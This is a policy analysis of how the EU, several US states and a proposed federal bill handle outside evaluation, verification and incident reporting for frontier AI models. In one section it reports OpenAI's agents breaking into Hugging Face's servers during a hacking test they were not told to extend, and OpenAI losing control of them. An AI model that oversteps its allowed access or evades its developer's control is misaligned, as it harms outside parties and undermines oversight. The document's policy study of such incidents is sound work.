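The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires labs that sign the code to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations".

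The appendix, as published in July 2025, lets a lab go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one the lab has already assessed. The second is when the lab started looking early and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception could matter a great deal, because few people are qualified.

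The Code calls for "appropriate" access for these evaluators but doesn't define the term. It accepts current best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* matches these standards to its three levels of access, with best practice as Level 1. Under the paper's interpretation, a lab could satisfy the Code without letting evaluators fine-tune the model to look for hidden abilities.

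Signatories also have to keep monitoring the model for risks after release and give some outside evaluators free access to it for this purpose. Researchers can apply for this access, but the lab selects the evaluators using criteria it publishes.

### American states and a federal bill

The United States has no federal law of this kind, so states have written their own. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators took part, though a lab can comply by reporting that none did. An earlier draft would have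 required annual audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law left them out.

SB 53 also addresses marginal risk. It lets labs disregard the danger of information that people could already find in much the same form, but only in "a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A lab can therefore count a textbook toward the baseline, but not a rival's chatbot. This makes it harder for a lab to excuse its model's risks on the grounds that an earlier model already posed them.

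Two more California laws, both from September 2026, cover the outsiders who do the checking. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to set rules for selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The law doesn't require any lab to use one. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, with standards for independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

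Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the lab complies with the law, not how dangerous its models are, so a lab that set itself easy thresholds and kept to them could pass.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like the California and Illinois laws, it requires reports of critical safety incidents, according to LawAI. A bill before the New York State Senate would add outside checks on whether developers follow their own frameworks.

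The state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state rules on AI (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In July 2026 a Republican and a Democrat introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. It would replace the California, New York and Illinois laws on catastrophic risk with a federal system.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains how that system would work. Large developers would undergo an annual compliance audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed verifier. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could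 suspend the model's development or use.

In September the bill was still in committee, and its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress doesn't pass it before the new session starts in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

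| Rule | The lab | Outside researchers | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (binding) and Code of Practice (optional) | Evaluates its models and reduces serious risks | Under the Code, qualified evaluators test the model, with two exceptions | The lab tracks and reports serious incidents |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Publishes a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments | No required role, but the lab states how far they took part | The lab reports critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
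| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (passed) | No new duty to seek an evaluation | The state designates verification organizations, and auditors register by 2029 | No new duty on labs |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Publishes a safety framework | An independent auditor checks compliance every year | The lab reports critical safety incidents |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Keeps a safety framework | No audit yet, though a bill proposes verification | The lab reports critical safety incidents |
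| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Publishes a framework and a report on each new model | Annual auditors, plus licensed verifiers at the largest labs | The lab reports critical safety incidents, under a wider definition |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Internal controls | An external auditor | No legal duty |

### Why OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face breach

California's reporting duty did not apply when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Goyal and colleagues explain that SB 53 covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly. There are four kinds:

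1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and nobody was hurt.
2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of conduct, but no reported damage came near that scale.
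3. The lab loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury. OpenAI did lose control, but again without an injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This needs no injury, but it excludes behavior in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

It is debatable whether the fourth kind applies. The law excludes deception only during an evaluation designed to produce it, though Goyal and colleagues summarize the exclusion as covering model behavior during an evaluation. OpenAI had designed a hacking test, and KQED points out that the company had told the models to hack but not to break into another company's servers. Even if the exclusion doesn't apply, California would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this revealed a greater risk of catastrophe.

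LawAI thinks it is "far from clear" whether the breach triggered the reporting laws, but a California emergency services official said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He spoke about two weeks before the outside investigators published their account of what the agents had done.

A reporting duty would not have revealed this incident sooner. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, so its deadline to report would have been 4 August, and it went public before then. The duty matters more when no victim has noticed and the lab would rather keep quiet. In August, OpenAI asked California to toughen the law, which it had once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

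The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a wider definition. It would cover loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt, and theft of a model's weights. The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified.

California's definition also leaves out most misuse by people. Anthropic would probably have no duty to report a campaign like GTG-1002's today, because people directed that campaign and it caused no known deaths or billion-dollar loss. Labs would rarely have to report fraud or influence operations either. SB 53 exempts the incident reports that labs do file from the state's public records law, so outside researchers can't use that law to obtain them.

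### Licensed verifiers and the danger of capture

An independent verification organization is a private body that a government licenses to judge whether an AI system meets a standard. The government sets the standard, and the verifiers decide how to test for it. The nonprofit Fathom (2026), the idea's main advocate, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislation, so competing verifiers will keep up better than fixed rules. The government could revoke a verifier's license if its work proved unreliable.

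The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers a stronger reason to find fault than today's invited evaluators have. A verifier would lose its license if a model it had verified failed to meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the lab ignored. But the lab would choose its verifier, so a lenient one could win more business. The bill tries to limit this by requiring verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to report their funding.

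The standard would be hard to apply. A lab meets it if its safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would therefore have to estimate the benefits as well as the risk, and a very profitable or useful model could pass with a higher risk than a mediocre one. Researchers still disagree about the much simpler question of whether GPT-6 Astra can break into a well-defended system.

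Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed criticism in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They warn of regulatory capture, in which the people who check an industry come to serve it. A license wouldn't by itself loosen labs' control over evaluations, and evaluators who move in the same circles as lab employees often agree with them about which risks matter.

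Kalkar and colleagues also think the laws are too narrow. Most of them concern catastrophic risks from the model itself, whereas a hospital or an employer needs to know what happens when its own staff use a product. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the government act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A verifier could apply that standard well without ever examining a biased hiring tool.

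Their proposed safeguards concentrate on access and money:

- The verifier records its questions, methods and information needs before testing begins.
- A separate oversight body checks that the requests are proportionate.
- An arbitrator makes a binding decision if the lab refuses.
- Verifiers receive their pay from a fund, which separates the company under review from the payment.
- A verifier can conclude that it had too little evidence, so a lab can't pass by withholding information.

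The last rule would have helped with several of the evaluations described earlier, which left important questions open because a visit was short or a model was missing. The arbitrator matters just as much for businesses that use somebody else's model. Michigan's auditor asked the state unemployment agency for data about its automated system, but the agency relied on an outside contractor and couldn't supply complete and timely records.

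Kalkar and colleagues also have an interest here, because they work for organizations in the evaluation field, including Humane Intelligence and the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, that could benefit if the law required more kinds of evaluation. A broader mandate would also spread a small number of qualified evaluators over many more systems. Their warning about capture would also apply under a narrower mandate, since a lab could influence a verifier that studied only bioweapons.

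### What researchers can ask of social media platforms

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already lets researchers apply for private data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society in the EU. A national regulator decides whether they qualify. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results. Kalkar and colleagues note that applicants must also show that the data and time they request are necessary and proportionate.

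The platform can object, for instance to protect trade secrets, but must then propose another way to provide the data or suggest different data that would serve the purpose. The regulator rules on the objection. Unlike a lab, a platform can't turn researchers away simply because they have criticized it before.

The detailed rules for this route took effect only on 29 October 2025, so even the first applicants have had little more than a year to get approval, obtain the data and finish a study. The same article also contains a simpler right to data that is already public on a platform, and the Commission has begun to enforce that right. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

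Article 40 would be a better precedent for usage logs than for model weights. Platform data and chatbot logs both record what people do, and both raise privacy problems that a secure research environment can reduce. Before granting access to a version of a model that does not refuse requests, a regulator would also have to judge whether the applicant might use it for an attack, which would take security expertise that a regulator of social media may not have.

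### What outsiders still can't demand

None of the rules in the table gives uninvited researchers a right to a model's weights, its internal activity, or a version without safeguards, or a general right to usage logs. Safe harbors for good-faith research remain voluntary. A researcher who finds a way around a public model's safeguards can tell California's emergency services office through its portal for critical safety incidents, but the finding alone probably wouldn't meet the definition of such an incident. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

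SB 53 protects certain employees who warn California's attorney general, federal authorities or the right people inside the company about a serious danger or a violation of the law. It doesn't protect them for telling outside evaluators such as METR or Apollo, so it largely doesn't cover a dispute like the one over OpenAI's October dismissals.

American law also lets labs decide how hard to look for misuse. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they identify critical safety incidents. It doesn't set a minimum detection rate or require them to search their logs for fraud, so a lab that looks less carefully will have fewer incidents to report.

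Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, proposed in October requiring developers to give "qualified" testers and auditors the access they need to assess risks and investigate serious incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The Democrats have since won the Senate, so Cantwell could chair the committee from January. The proposal's effect would depend on who decides which testers are qualified. If the labs decide, it would mostly formalize what they already do, but a public body could open the work to researchers whom no lab has invited.
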